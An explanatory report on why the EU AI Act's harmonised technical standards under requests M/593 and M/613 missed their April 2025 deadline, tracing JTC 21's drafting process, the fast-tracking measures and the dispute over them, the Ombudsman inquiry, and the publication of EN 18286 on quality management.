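# Missed deadlines for the EU AI Act's technical standards (request M/593)

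## What was due in April 2025, and why did the date matter?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Apart from its outright bans, its strictest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. These include software that screens job applicants, scores credit or identifies people from biometric data, and AI inside products such as medical devices. The Act's designers expected companies to show compliance mainly by following technical standards. In May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write those standards by 30 April 2025 (request M/593). None was ready by then, and the first appeared in July 2026.

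### How the Act relies on standards

The Act sets its requirements in general terms. Article 15, for instance, requires developers to give a high-risk system "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but specifies no figure, metric or test. This is a deliberate approach, which the European Commission traces to 1985 in a reply to the European Ombudsman (the EU's watchdog for maladministration). Since then, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support a particular law.

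A harmonised standard gains special legal force only through citation, when the European Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that anyone who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. According to the Commission, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts a system has to disprove conformity. Because the presumption applies only to the requirements a standard covers, every harmonised standard has an annex matching its clauses to articles of the law.

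Nobody has to use the standards. *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*, a set of slides from early 2024 by André, a Commission official, calls them "one way to comply". A provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name) that doesn't use them must decide for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is, choose its own tests, and defend those choices to whoever checks them. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, makers of biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise they must bring in an outside assessment body.

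It is debatable how free the choice is in practice. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of September 2025, notes that following harmonised standards "can be the only way" for companies to demonstrate compliance with EU product safety law in general. This seems likely to apply even more to AI, where companies and assessors have few established methods to use instead.

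When suitable harmonised standards are missing, the Commission may adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. These give the same presumption of conformity, but harmonised standards take priority. According to JD Supra's *Standardization for Compliance in the European Union's AI Act*, the Commission may step in if the standards bodies refuse its request, deliver late, or deliver something inadequate. Under the text of the law, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 41 Common specifications*, it may also do so only if no suitable standard is cited in the Official Journal and it expects to cite none within a reasonable period.

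### What the Commission asked for

M/593 is formally Implementing Decision C(2023) 3215 of 22 May 2023. CEN and CENELEC, whose members are Europe's national standards bodies, accepted it. It lists ten areas. The Commission replaced the decision in June 2025 with an amended request, M/613, and kept the same ten. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) ties each area to an article of the final Act:

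| Area | Article | What the standards have to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | A continuous process for finding and reducing risks over the system's whole life |
| Datasets | 10 | Quality and governance of the data used to build the system |
| Logging | 12 | Automatic records of what the system does |
| Transparency | 13 | Information for deployers, the organisations that use the system |
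| Human oversight | 14 | Means for people to supervise the system and intervene |
| Accuracy | 15(3) | How to select, declare, measure and validate accuracy metrics |
| Robustness | 15(4) | Resilience to errors and faults |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | Resilience to attacks |
| Quality management | 17 | The provider's internal procedures, including monitoring after the system is on the market |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Procedures for checking a system, whether the provider or an outside body does the checking |

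Accuracy is one example of how much the request leaves to the standards. The request defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and distinguishes this from statistical accuracy, which is only one possible measure. Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission’s AI standardisation request*, welcomed the definition and used cancer diagnosis to show why it matters. If one patient in a hundred has cancer, software that declares everyone healthy is 99% statistically accurate but useless, because it misses every case. The standards therefore have to specify which metrics suit which kinds of system.

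According to *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a presentation from the committee writing the standards, the plan is to cover the ten areas with five foundational standards: a trustworthiness framework, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. These are supplemented by further standards on matters such as datasets, bias and computer vision.

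In May 2023 there was no AI Act for standards to support, so M/593 requested "European standards" rather than harmonised ones. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) already anticipated an amendment once legislators had adopted the Act. Even if the standards had been delivered on time, the Commission could not have cited them without that amendment.

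### Who writes the standards

JTC 21, a joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is responsible for drafting the standards. The Danish national standards body hosts its secretariat. Experts join through their national standards bodies. They come from more than 20 countries and include researchers, consumer representatives, and people from NGOs and from large and small companies.

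JTC 21 does its substantive work in working groups. Working Group 2, which covers operational aspects, is responsible for three of the central drafts: risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Small Business Standards, an association for smaller firms, runs it. Working Group 1 is a strategic advisory group, with a forum for keeping the standards consistent with one another and a task group on inclusiveness under the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The Commission had seven officials registered with JTC 21 when it replied to the Ombudsman. They attend meetings and explain the law but do not vote or draft.

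Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group whose complaint prompted the Ombudsman's inquiry, says that a few large technology companies dominate the committee. The European Commission disputes this, citing a questionnaire from the inclusiveness task group in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders cannot check either account because the Commission holds no official statistics and the committee's membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

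### From working draft to citation

A standard starts as a working draft inside a working group. The group circulates successive versions among its members, the wider committee may comment, and the experts work through the comments until the group agrees the text is ready. Drafting has a target date but no set length. Under CEN's *Drafting of European Standards up to Enquiry stage*, the committee's leaders may change the date once, and the committee can then vote to add another 39 weeks.

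The next stage is the Public Enquiry, in which anyone can comment on the draft through a national standards body. Under the procedure in force when JTC 21 was working towards its deadline, CEN allowed 25 weeks for this stage: five for editing, eight for translation and twelve for the enquiry itself. The national bodies cast a weighted vote at the end of the enquiry, and the committee must then decide on every comment, including those that accompany a yes vote.

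Drafts of harmonised standards also undergo a HAS assessment, a check of whether the text meets the conditions for citation. Normally an outside consultant does this in 35 days, while the draft is being edited and translated. For the AI Act, the Commission chose to use its own staff instead.

The national bodies vote again on the finished text, in the Formal Vote. CENELEC's *Formal Vote* gave them eight weeks in 2025, while the October 2026 version of CEN's *Formal Vote* gives them four. A committee may skip the vote if the enquiry went well and led to no technical changes, and no negative HAS assessment is outstanding. Ratification follows one month after a positive result. For publication, CEN allows five weeks to prepare the final text, two for proofreading and four for translation.

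The Commission then checks whether the standard meets the terms of the request and provides the level of protection required under the Act. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard. Member states and the European Parliament can still object afterwards, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

*Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*, a 2026 position paper by CEN-CENELEC, reports that drafting a harmonised standard from scratch took an average of 3.1 years, based on 2024 data. Getting a published standard cited took another 1.2 years on average, including 0.9 years for the Commission's procedure. CEN and CENELEC defend themselves in the paper against the charge of slowness, but the citation figures come from the Commission's own evaluation.

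The deadline in M/593 was tight. It gave CEN and CENELEC a little over 23 months, compared with the average of about 37, although JTC 21 had already existed for almost two years and had some earlier work to build on. The enquiry procedure, an eight-week Formal Vote and the month before ratification take about 37 weeks in total. To meet the deadline of 30 April 2025, a finished draft therefore had to leave the working group by mid-August 2024, two weeks after the Act entered into force, and that schedule leaves no time for dealing with comments.

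### Which date, and how much time it left

CEN and CENELEC's final report was formally due on 30 April 2025, under Article 3 of the original decision, as quoted in the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025). JTC 21's presentation to the Council of the EU gives April 2025 as the deadline for adopting the standards. The Commission's 2022 draft had set an earlier date, 31 January 2025, for both the standards and the final report because, as CEN-CENELEC's *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request* records, the Commission then expected the Act to apply from the end of 2024 or the beginning of 2025.

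Press reports often give the deadline as August 2025 instead of 30 April. Two days before the April deadline, Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews, citing CEN-CENELEC, that the standards had been due in August. That date probably comes from the draft amendment of January 2025, in which the Commission proposed moving the deadline from 30 April to 31 August 2025. The Commission did not adopt the amended request until 23 June 2025, almost eight weeks after the original deadline. The adopted text has 31 August 2025 as the new deadline, while JTC 21 gives it as August 2026.

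Some press accounts also give autumn 2025 as the deadline, but no version of the request sets an autumn deadline for the standards. The date may come from the timeline in André's slides, which placed both the deadline and citation in the second half of 2025 and marked the deadline "exact date TBC".

The April date mattered because most of the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, which would have given companies 15 months between finished standards and binding law. The rules for AI inside regulated products were to follow a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) has since postponed both dates. Much of the 15 months would have passed before the Commission cited the standards in the Official Journal. At the 2024 average of 1.2 years, standards finished on 30 April 2025 would have been cited around the middle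 of July 2026, about three weeks before the rules applied. CEN-CENELEC report that citation has since become faster, with the Commission's part down to 0.7 years in 2026 and the wait before it largely gone. At that pace, companies would have had between six and seven months with cited standards. They could have started earlier from the published texts, at the risk that the Commission would cite a standard only in part, or not at all.

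## Why did the work miss its deadline?

On 1 August 2024, the day the AI Act entered into force, JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, expected the April 2025 deadline to be postponed and the standards to be ready by the end of 2025, according to Brandstätter's *Deadline for AI standards to be postponed, EU standards chief says* (2024). Later forecasts appear in Kroet's *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, in JTC 21's presentation to the Council of the EU, and in *Standard Setting* by Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), an online guide last updated in July 2025.

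| Date | Who set or forecast it | Standards expected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | JTC 21's chair | End of 2025 | Brandstätter |
| November 2024 | JTC 21's chair | Late 2025 or early 2026 | Pouget and colleagues |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC | Work extends into 2026 | Kroet |
| May 2025 | JTC 21's internal timeline, according to media reports | Most of them shortly after 2 August 2026 | Pouget and colleagues |
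| June 2025 | The Commission, as the new deadline in M/613 | August 2026 according to JTC 21; 31 August 2025 in the legal text | Council of the EU; European Commission |
| September 2025 | JTC 21 | Third or fourth quarter of 2026, for the first standards | Council of the EU |

In August 2024, the expected finish was 17 months away. In September 2025, after 13 more months of work, even the first standards were still up to 15 months away. A month later, CEN and CENELEC set a target of the fourth quarter of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). CADE's later report, *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, puts several of the standards as late as April 2027.

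The drafts were far from finished when the deadline passed. JTC 21 sent the Commission six provisional drafts in February 2025, and in April most of the drafts were still going through comments inside the committee, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a bulletin that JTC 21's inclusiveness task group reviews. To meet the deadline, the drafts would have had to leave the working groups in August 2024.

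### What M/613 changed

CEN and CENELEC told the Commission about "significant delays" in their six-monthly report of September 2024, and the Commission responded with M/613. M/613 set a new date and switched to harmonised standards. It also updated the annex that sets out what the standards must contain, basing it on the final Act. Under the new annex, standards may not contradict the Act's definitions, must share a common set of terms, and must list any relevant requirements they do not cover. CEN and CENELEC may build on international standards only where these are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach.

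The Commission also tightened its supervision. CEN and CENELEC now had to report every three months, give the Commission access to their overall project plan, and supply a detailed schedule for every standard within two months of notification. The Commission adopted M/613 on 23 June 2025, so the schedule was due in late August at the earliest, about a week before the standards themselves were due under the legal text. Nobody can have expected JTC 21 to meet the deadline for the standards, which the Commission seems simply to have carried over from its January 2025 draft.

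Missing the deadline carries no automatic penalty. Pouget and colleagues note that M/593 stayed in effect after 30 April. Its replacement, M/613, runs until 28 February 2027, a year longer than M/593 would have.

### The late legal text

The Commission based M/593 on its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The Act's final text appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, almost 14 months after the request and a little over nine months before the deadline. Until then, JTC 21 was drafting standards for requirements that could still change.

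Quality management is the clearest example of work the committee then had to start afresh. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, came out in December 2023, and European standards bodies generally prefer to adopt a suitable international standard if one exists. But according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees the Act, indicated in May 2024 that this one did not fully match the final Act. JTC 21 needed a European standard instead, prEN 18286, and approved the project only in October 2024, about six months before the deadline.

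In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission says that ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act define "risk" differently and that their management systems have different purposes. Under the Act, risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the purpose of quality management is compliance with the law. Smith adds that ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation select from a list of controls, whereas a harmonised standard may not leave the provider that kind of arbitrary choice. The mismatch seems to involve the Act's whole approach to regulation, so an earlier legal text would have revealed it sooner, but a new standard would still have been needed.

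Other international work was of limited use for similar reasons. By May 2025 CEN and CENELEC had published 11 documents on AI, eight of them adopted from the international bodies ISO and IEC. They included guidance on risk management, but JTC 21 still had to write its own risk management standard for the Act.

The late legal text cannot be the main cause of the delay, however. JTC 21 began prEN 18286 after the Act was final, and the draft entered Public Enquiry on 30 October 2025, a year after the project's approval and ahead of every other standard written for the request. The risk management standard, which JTC 21 was already drafting in September 2024, took longer. The Commission also left the request's ten areas unchanged when it amended the request. If the changing legal text had been the main obstacle, the other drafts should have progressed at about the same speed as prEN 18286 once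 the Act was final.

### Consensus and the 400 reconsideration requests

The experts in a working group have to approve a draft unanimously or, failing that, by consensus. They settle comments on the draft clause by clause over a series of meetings. They can also file reconsideration requests, which appear to be a way to reopen points the group has already settled.

By May 2025, Working Group 2 had two drafts out for committee ballot at the same time, one on quality management and one on risk management. The quality management draft drew more than 1,100 comments and the risk management draft more than 1,300, ETUC reported in September. On 14 October the group agreed unanimously on the quality management text. The risk management draft went into a further round, with more than 400 reconsideration requests, almost a third of the original number of comments. By November, according to ETUC, the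 group had dealt with the requests on definitions and on the requirements for a risk management system, and was still working on the clause about the risk management process. In December it was finishing the requests, reviewing the annexes, and clarifying which organisations the standard applies to, and it hoped to finish the draft by the middle of the month. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* lists the Public Enquiry as open until 30 July 2026.

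The two drafts had the same working group and similar numbers of comments, so the procedure alone cannot explain why one took so much longer. The subject probably mattered more. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to reduce risks until what remains is "acceptable", and a standard has to help them decide what is acceptable and, as Pouget and colleagues ask, to whom. They contrast this with food safety, where experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million and anyone with a laboratory can check it. AI systems are too varied, and experience with them too short, for that kind of threshold. The European Commission said in its January 2025 draft that nobody had previously written detailed test methods for risks to fundamental rights on the model of product safety law. Smith says the Commission was requesting standards in areas with no existing state of the art. Writing a standard usually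 means agreeing on which established practice to adopt, but here the experts often had to develop the practice as well.

The size of the committee probably slowed the work. Smith calls JTC 21 one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. In March 2025 it advised its working groups on how to run meetings with large numbers of experts, and about 200 people registered for its meeting that November.

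Wider disagreements can arise in the Public Enquiry, when national bodies may ask for opposite changes. These do not explain the missed deadline, because no draft written for the request had reached that stage by April 2025. When national bodies disagree, the experts can look for a compromise, reject a comment and risk a "no" from that country in the Formal Vote, or drop the disputed material, which leaves a standard that covers less of the law.

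### Disputes over scope and content

The request covered ten areas, but by December 2025 JTC 21 had at least 14 drafts under way on them, counting the projects ETUC describes and leaving out ISO/IEC 42001, which JTC 21 was adopting separately. Several drafts overlap. Logging, for example, is part of the trustworthiness framework and also has its own international standard, which JTC 21 is developing jointly with ISO and IEC. Accuracy comes up in the trustworthiness framework and in the drafts on computer vision and natural language processing.

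The working groups have to negotiate each overlap because M/613 requires the standards to form one coherent system. Working Group 5, which writes the cybersecurity standard, met the other groups to settle common terms and decide how far security risks belonged in the general risk management standard. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it mainly criticised their level of detail, structure and scope, and how they fitted together. The committee's coherence forum still expected "inconsistencies, gaps and overlaps" at the end of the year.

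The scope of prEN 18229, the trustworthiness framework, was still unsettled after the deadline. The standard was meant to cover logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness in one document. ETUC reported that Working Group 4 was still deciding in June 2025 whether to split it. The group later did so because some subjects were further along than others. By November, more than six months after the standard was due, JTC 21 had approved new scopes for both parts. Part 1 covers transparency, logging and human oversight, and part 2 covers accuracy and robustness. Under the new scopes, both parts are mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

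In June 2025 the working group expected to send the cybersecurity draft to Public Enquiry in July. In September, according to the newsletter, it was still due to go out "shortly", and by November the group had passed it to the Commission for a preview. The Commission found that the draft needed a series of improvements before it could qualify as a harmonised standard. The drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite, aiming for a new version before Christmas and another round of comments until the end of January 2026. The Public Enquiry was still open in July 2026.

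The Commission had already given JTC 21 a preliminary assessment of the cybersecurity draft in the spring of 2025, yet the autumn version still fell short. Either the drafters had trouble turning the feedback into the kind of text the Commission wanted, or the feedback was not specific enough. The Commission's comments are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which.

CEN-CENELEC argue that procedures of this kind are the main reason harmonised standards take longer than others, but their own figures only partly support this. In 2024, a European standard written from scratch took an average of 3.1 years to draft if it was harmonised and 2.6 years if it was not. The extra checks may account for that difference of about half a year, but most of the time goes into ordinary drafting. The gap is much wider for standards based on international work, which took 4.4 years if harmonised and 2.7 if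 not. This is another reason to doubt that ISO/IEC 42001 would have been a quick solution.

### Who was available to write them

CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who write the standards. Most have employers who cover their time and travel, and the rest rely on limited grants or their own money. In March 2025 JTC 21 issued a health and safety paper with advice on coping with stress from heavy workloads. The EUACT-AI project offered experts funding to take part in meetings and drafting, but applications closed on 27 March, five weeks before the standards were due.

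Many of the volunteers also had no experience of drafting standards. JTC 21 told the Council that high interest in the committee had brought in these experts. Harmonised standards are hard for beginners to write because their clauses have to match the law, their tests have to be reproducible, and they may not simply restate the legal text. CEN and CENELEC ran a "bootcamp" on these rules for JTC 21's experts on 19 June 2025, seven weeks after the deadline. The French standards body was still preparing training materials for the committee's members in December.

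The shortage is clearest in the drafts on data. In June 2025 JTC 21 planned to put the datasets and bias standards to a ballot in August. By November it tentatively expected working drafts in December, and in December it expected them in late 2025 or early 2026. The December ETUC newsletter has the note "More contributions needed" for datasets but not for bias, although the two standards slipped together. Also in December, Working Group 2 had to relaunch the editorial team for the conformity assessment draft, which was supposed to go to ballot by September.

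JTC 21 spent some of its limited capacity on work the Commission had not requested. A standard on the competences of professional AI ethicists, which was not part of the request, entered Public Enquiry on 18 September 2025, six weeks before prEN 18286. Different people may have written the two standards, so stopping work on the first might not have sped up the second.

### Two explanations for the same delay

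At JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials said the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. Two months earlier, JTC 21 had emphasized other causes to the Council, saying that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, and that consensus among many interests took time. It listed the influx of inexperienced drafters third.

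The two explanations suggest different remedies. If expertise was short, CEN and CENELEC needed to find more specialists or give the drafting to the few they had. The Commission was already paying for some of this through its grants to the standards bodies, which can cover subcontracted experts where technical knowledge is missing, according to its *General FAQ*. If the problem was reaching consensus, more specialists might only add to the comments, and the standards bodies would have to choose between waiting longer and accepting less agreement.

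Each account leaves out something awkward for the body giving it. The Commission did not blame its own request, which it had issued before the AI Act became law. JTC 21 did not tell the Council that some drafts lacked contributors. Earlier in the year, the Commission had been closer to JTC 21's view, when it justified the new deadline in M/613 by saying that the subject was "technically complex and novel".

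JTC 21's account fits the evidence better for risk management, where there were plenty of comments but they were hard to settle. The Commission's account fits better for datasets and probably for cybersecurity, though the work there may have lacked skill in writing harmonised standards more than knowledge of AI.

### Was 23 months ever realistic?

European standards take six years on average to develop, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), which reports a Commission proposal to cut this to four. That average, 6.1 years in the Commission's evaluation, includes the wait for citation and the time the Commission takes to prepare and adopt a request, about 1.7 years. The fair comparison for the 23 months in M/593 is therefore the 3.1 years for drafting alone.

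Even by that measure, the deadline was unrealistic. Counting 3.1 years from 22 May 2023 gives the end of June 2026, 14 months after the deadline, and the first standard came out in July 2026. JTC 21 had started work earlier, but before there was a request or a final law. AI was also not an easy subject to standardise faster than average. Smith lists earlier delays under EU laws on medical devices, radio equipment and machinery, and says the revision of a cement standard has been going on for over a decade.

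The Commission appears to have set the deadline by working back from the date it expected the Act to apply, with little regard for how long such standards usually take. CEN and CENELEC accepted the deadline, but that is weak evidence that they thought they could meet it. According to Pouget and colleagues, standards bodies usually accept the Commission's requests even when they doubt the timetable.

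The unrealistic deadline explains only part of the delay. A harmonised standard developed at average speed would have been finished by mid-2026, but the standards on datasets and bias had not yet reached Public Enquiry by then. JTC 21 expected that stage to begin in September.

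## What did CEN and CENELEC do to speed up, and did it work?

Between September and November 2025, CEN, CENELEC and the Commission changed how JTC 21 worked, aiming to have the main standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. One of them, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026, but the experts had agreed its text before most of the changes took effect. All the other requested standards were still in development that month.

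### The measures

On 30 September 2025 the Technical Boards that oversee the two organisations' committees stopped registering new JTC 21 projects with no direct link to M/593 or M/613. ETUC reported that the pause applies until the requested standards have been through Public Enquiry and the responsible working group has dealt with the comments. This presumably leaves experts more time for the overdue drafts, but it did not affect projects already under way. In December, Working Group 4, which was writing the trustworthiness framework, had five other documents in progress, on subjects such as environmental impact and AI ethics. All five were still in development in July 2026, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité.

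At their meeting of 14–16 October, the Boards went further and asked JTC 21 to have small groups of experts already active in the committee finish six of the most delayed drafts. The whole working group had been settling comments on the risk management draft since May. Under the new arrangement, the small group finishes the draft, and the working group then receives it, in CEN-CENELEC's words, "for information and final comments". CEN-CENELEC's statement does not name the six drafts, but *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, says they concern trustworthiness, datasets and bias.

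At the same meeting, the Boards allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a Formal Vote if the vote in the Public Enquiry is positive. Skipping the Formal Vote saves eight weeks, but postponing the Enquiry comments saves more. JTC 21 leaves those comments for the next version, which it starts preparing immediately after publication. The first version therefore keeps any faults that the Enquiry revealed, and companies may soon have to adapt to a second one. CMS advised its clients to expect early revisions.

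The ordinary rules of CEN and CENELEC already let a committee skip the vote if the Enquiry had led to no technical changes. The new step was to postpone the comments so that there would be no changes to vote on. This greatly stretches an exception suited to drafts that hardly anyone wants to change, but the quality and risk management drafts had each drawn more than 1,000 comments inside the committee alone.

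At its November meeting in Copenhagen, JTC 21 received a new delivery calendar with strict time limits for settling comments, although ETUC said the dates would change as the working groups progressed. Commission officials also confirmed there that they would carry out the HAS assessment of every requested standard before it went to Public Enquiry.

The early assessment adds time at first because it no longer overlaps with editing and translation. It saves time later if the European Commission finds defects before the national bodies vote. It also makes skipping the Formal Vote more feasible, since the vote can't be skipped while a negative assessment is outstanding. According to the Commission, problems that led to rejection or revision at the citation stage were common when it relied on outside consultants.

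CEN and CENELEC set one target for the whole package and did not estimate how much time each measure would save. The target was ambitious, because a month earlier JTC 21 had expected only the first standards by then.

### The dispute over consensus

The leaders of several standards projects objected publicly within days. In a letter published on 23 October in MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the usual procedure, arguing that giving the drafts to hand-picked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. The project leaders knew the drafts well, but they were also defending their own role, since the decision took some of the work away from them.

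CEN and CENELEC replied on the same day, calling the step "exceptional" and meant to ensure timely delivery, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025). In their own statement, they also called it temporary and said the working groups would still see each draft and the Public Enquiry would remain open to everyone. They said they had consulted "institutional partners" and the organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers in European standardisation.

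This reply is only partly convincing. National bodies can still reject a draft in the Enquiry, so the small groups cannot impose a standard on them. But the measures matter more in combination than the reply's separate treatment of them suggests. The working group can comment on a draft, but its agreement is not required, and the first version can be published without changes in response to the Enquiry comments. A standard could therefore be published with wording that only a small group had negotiated, after a vote in which national bodies could accept or reject the text but not amend it.

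JTC 21's chair responded to the concerns by drawing up an implementation plan with the project leaders and the convenors who run the working groups. ETUC reported that the plan took the experts' concerns into account, but did not say how. The Commission, which had earlier urged CEN and CENELEC to act on the delay, supported the Boards' decisions at the Copenhagen meeting.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

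Outsiders have little chance of finding out who sits in the drafting groups, because JTC 21's working documents are confidential and its code of conduct restricts what experts may reveal about other participants' identity and affiliation. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was not ensuring a transparent and balanced process. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry into this secrecy on 26 September, and it was under way when the Boards met.

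The campaign group wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. Under its proposal, the Commission would publish the experts' affiliations, consultants would disclose their clients, and the minutes and working documents would be public. The group relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to them.

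The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it must monitor the work closely, but that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited. It concluded that the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes, and argued that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the court had not ruled on documents from the drafting process, and asked for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

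The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested how. Because the inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, it did not settle the project leaders' claim that the Technical Boards had broken CEN and CENELEC's own rules.

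### How EN 18286 reached publication

EN 18286 sets requirements for a provider's quality system, which covers internal procedures from design and data management to the reporting of serious incidents. "Quality" here means compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. A company can build these procedures into a quality system it already has, such as one for medical devices.

Working Group 2 agreed the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the Technical Boards began their meeting, so the new drafting groups had no part in it. The Public Enquiry opened 16 days later, which was fast given that the procedure allowed 13 weeks for editing and translation alone. It ran for the usual 12 weeks, until 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC may have begun editing and translation before the final agreement, because iTeh Standards' online catalogue entry, *prEN 18286*, gives 10 September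 as the due date for submitting the draft to the Enquiry.

CEN and CENELEC almost certainly held a Formal Vote on EN 18286, even though the October decision would have let them skip it. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a later catalogue entry, records the "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" on 11 June 2026. JTC 21 also seems to have revised the text after the Enquiry instead of leaving every comment for the next version. The Enquiry draft was for organisations that provide AI systems, while the later entry describes a standard primarily for those placing high-risk systems on the market or putting them into service.

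Sources give different approval dates for EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) gives June, while Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates adoption to 12 July. The first is probably the date of the vote and the second the date of ratification a month later. BSI, the British standards body, announced on 24 July that the standard had been published (*EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management*, 2026).

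Publication came about six months earlier than the catalogue had forecast when the Enquiry opened. It came 21 months after JTC 21 had approved the project, well below the average of about 37 months. The acceleration measures can explain little of this speed, because the experts had already done most of the drafting and the period from the end of the Enquiry to the end of the vote still took 20 weeks. The new time limits may have kept that period from taking longer.

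Citation was also fast. According to Digital Policy Alert, it took effect on 14 October 2026 through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, about three months after adoption. The Commission's part alone takes 0.7 years on average. Its early reviews of the drafts probably helped.

Providers that follow EN 18286 are now presumed to meet the quality management requirements in Article 17, but they still lack the standards meant to accompany it. For example, the Enquiry draft of EN 18286 refers readers to the risk management standard for more information on fundamental rights, but that standard was still a working draft at the time.

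### The other requested standards

The table compares JTC 21's plans in late 2025, as ETUC reported them, with the stage each standard had reached in July 2026. The July entries come from Portail Qualité, with Enquiry dates added from Danish Standards.

| Standard | Plan in late 2025 | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Enquiry closes 22 January 2026 | Published, then cited in October |
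| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Draft finished by mid-December 2025 | Enquiry open until 30 July |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | Enquiry opens 23 January 2026 | In development, now as three parts |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2 at the time) | Enquiry opens 11 February 2026 | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Comments settled by the end of January 2026 | Enquiry open |
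| Conformity assessment (prEN 18285) | Enquiry opens by February 2026 | In development |
| Datasets (prEN 18284) | Working draft in late 2025 or early 2026 | In development, Enquiry expected in September |
| Bias (prEN 18283) | Working draft in late 2025 or early 2026 | In development, Enquiry expected in September |
| Computer vision (prEN 18281 and prEN 18288) | Comments on working drafts until 17 December 2025 | In development |
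| Natural language processing (ISO/IEC 23282) | Comments on committee draft until 12 December 2025 | In development |
| AI system logging (ISO/IEC 24970) | Enquiry closes 10 February 2026 | In development |

The schedules slipped even with the measures in place. If the Enquiry on risk management lasted the usual 12 weeks, it opened in early May 2026, almost five months after Working Group 2 had hoped to finish the draft. The cybersecurity standard was also late.

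EN 18286 appears to be the only requested standard published by early December 2026, so CEN and CENELEC are set to miss the fourth-quarter target for most of the others. If the risk management standard takes as long after its Enquiry as EN 18286 did, they will adopt it around the turn of the year. Skipping the Formal Vote and postponing the comments could have saved several months, so the option is far more valuable for this standard than it was for EN 18286. The standards on datasets and bias have even less time, because a 12-week Enquiry that opened at the start of September would end in late November, and ratification would then take until the end of December even without a Formal Vote.

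The measures may still have saved some time. The standards on datasets and bias, which were among the fast-tracked subjects according to CMS, had no working drafts in early December 2025. At the time, JTC 21 expected them to reach Enquiry nine months later. EN 18286 took a year from project approval to the same stage. The small drafting groups may have helped, especially as a shortage of contributors had been part of the problem, but there is no way to know how long the work would have taken without them.

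### What happened to accuracy and robustness

By July 2026 JTC 21 had divided the trustworthiness framework a second time, probably for the same reason as the first. It now had three parts: logging (prEN 18229-1), transparency (prEN 18229-2) and human oversight (prEN 18229-3). Because the new division changed the numbering, prEN 18229-2 refers to accuracy and robustness in documents from 2025, not transparency.

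It is unclear what happened to the draft standard on accuracy and robustness. M/613 still requires standards on both, so JTC 21 cannot simply drop them. Portail Qualité names only 17 of the 35 standards and other documents that the committee was developing, and the draft could be among the other 18 under a new number.

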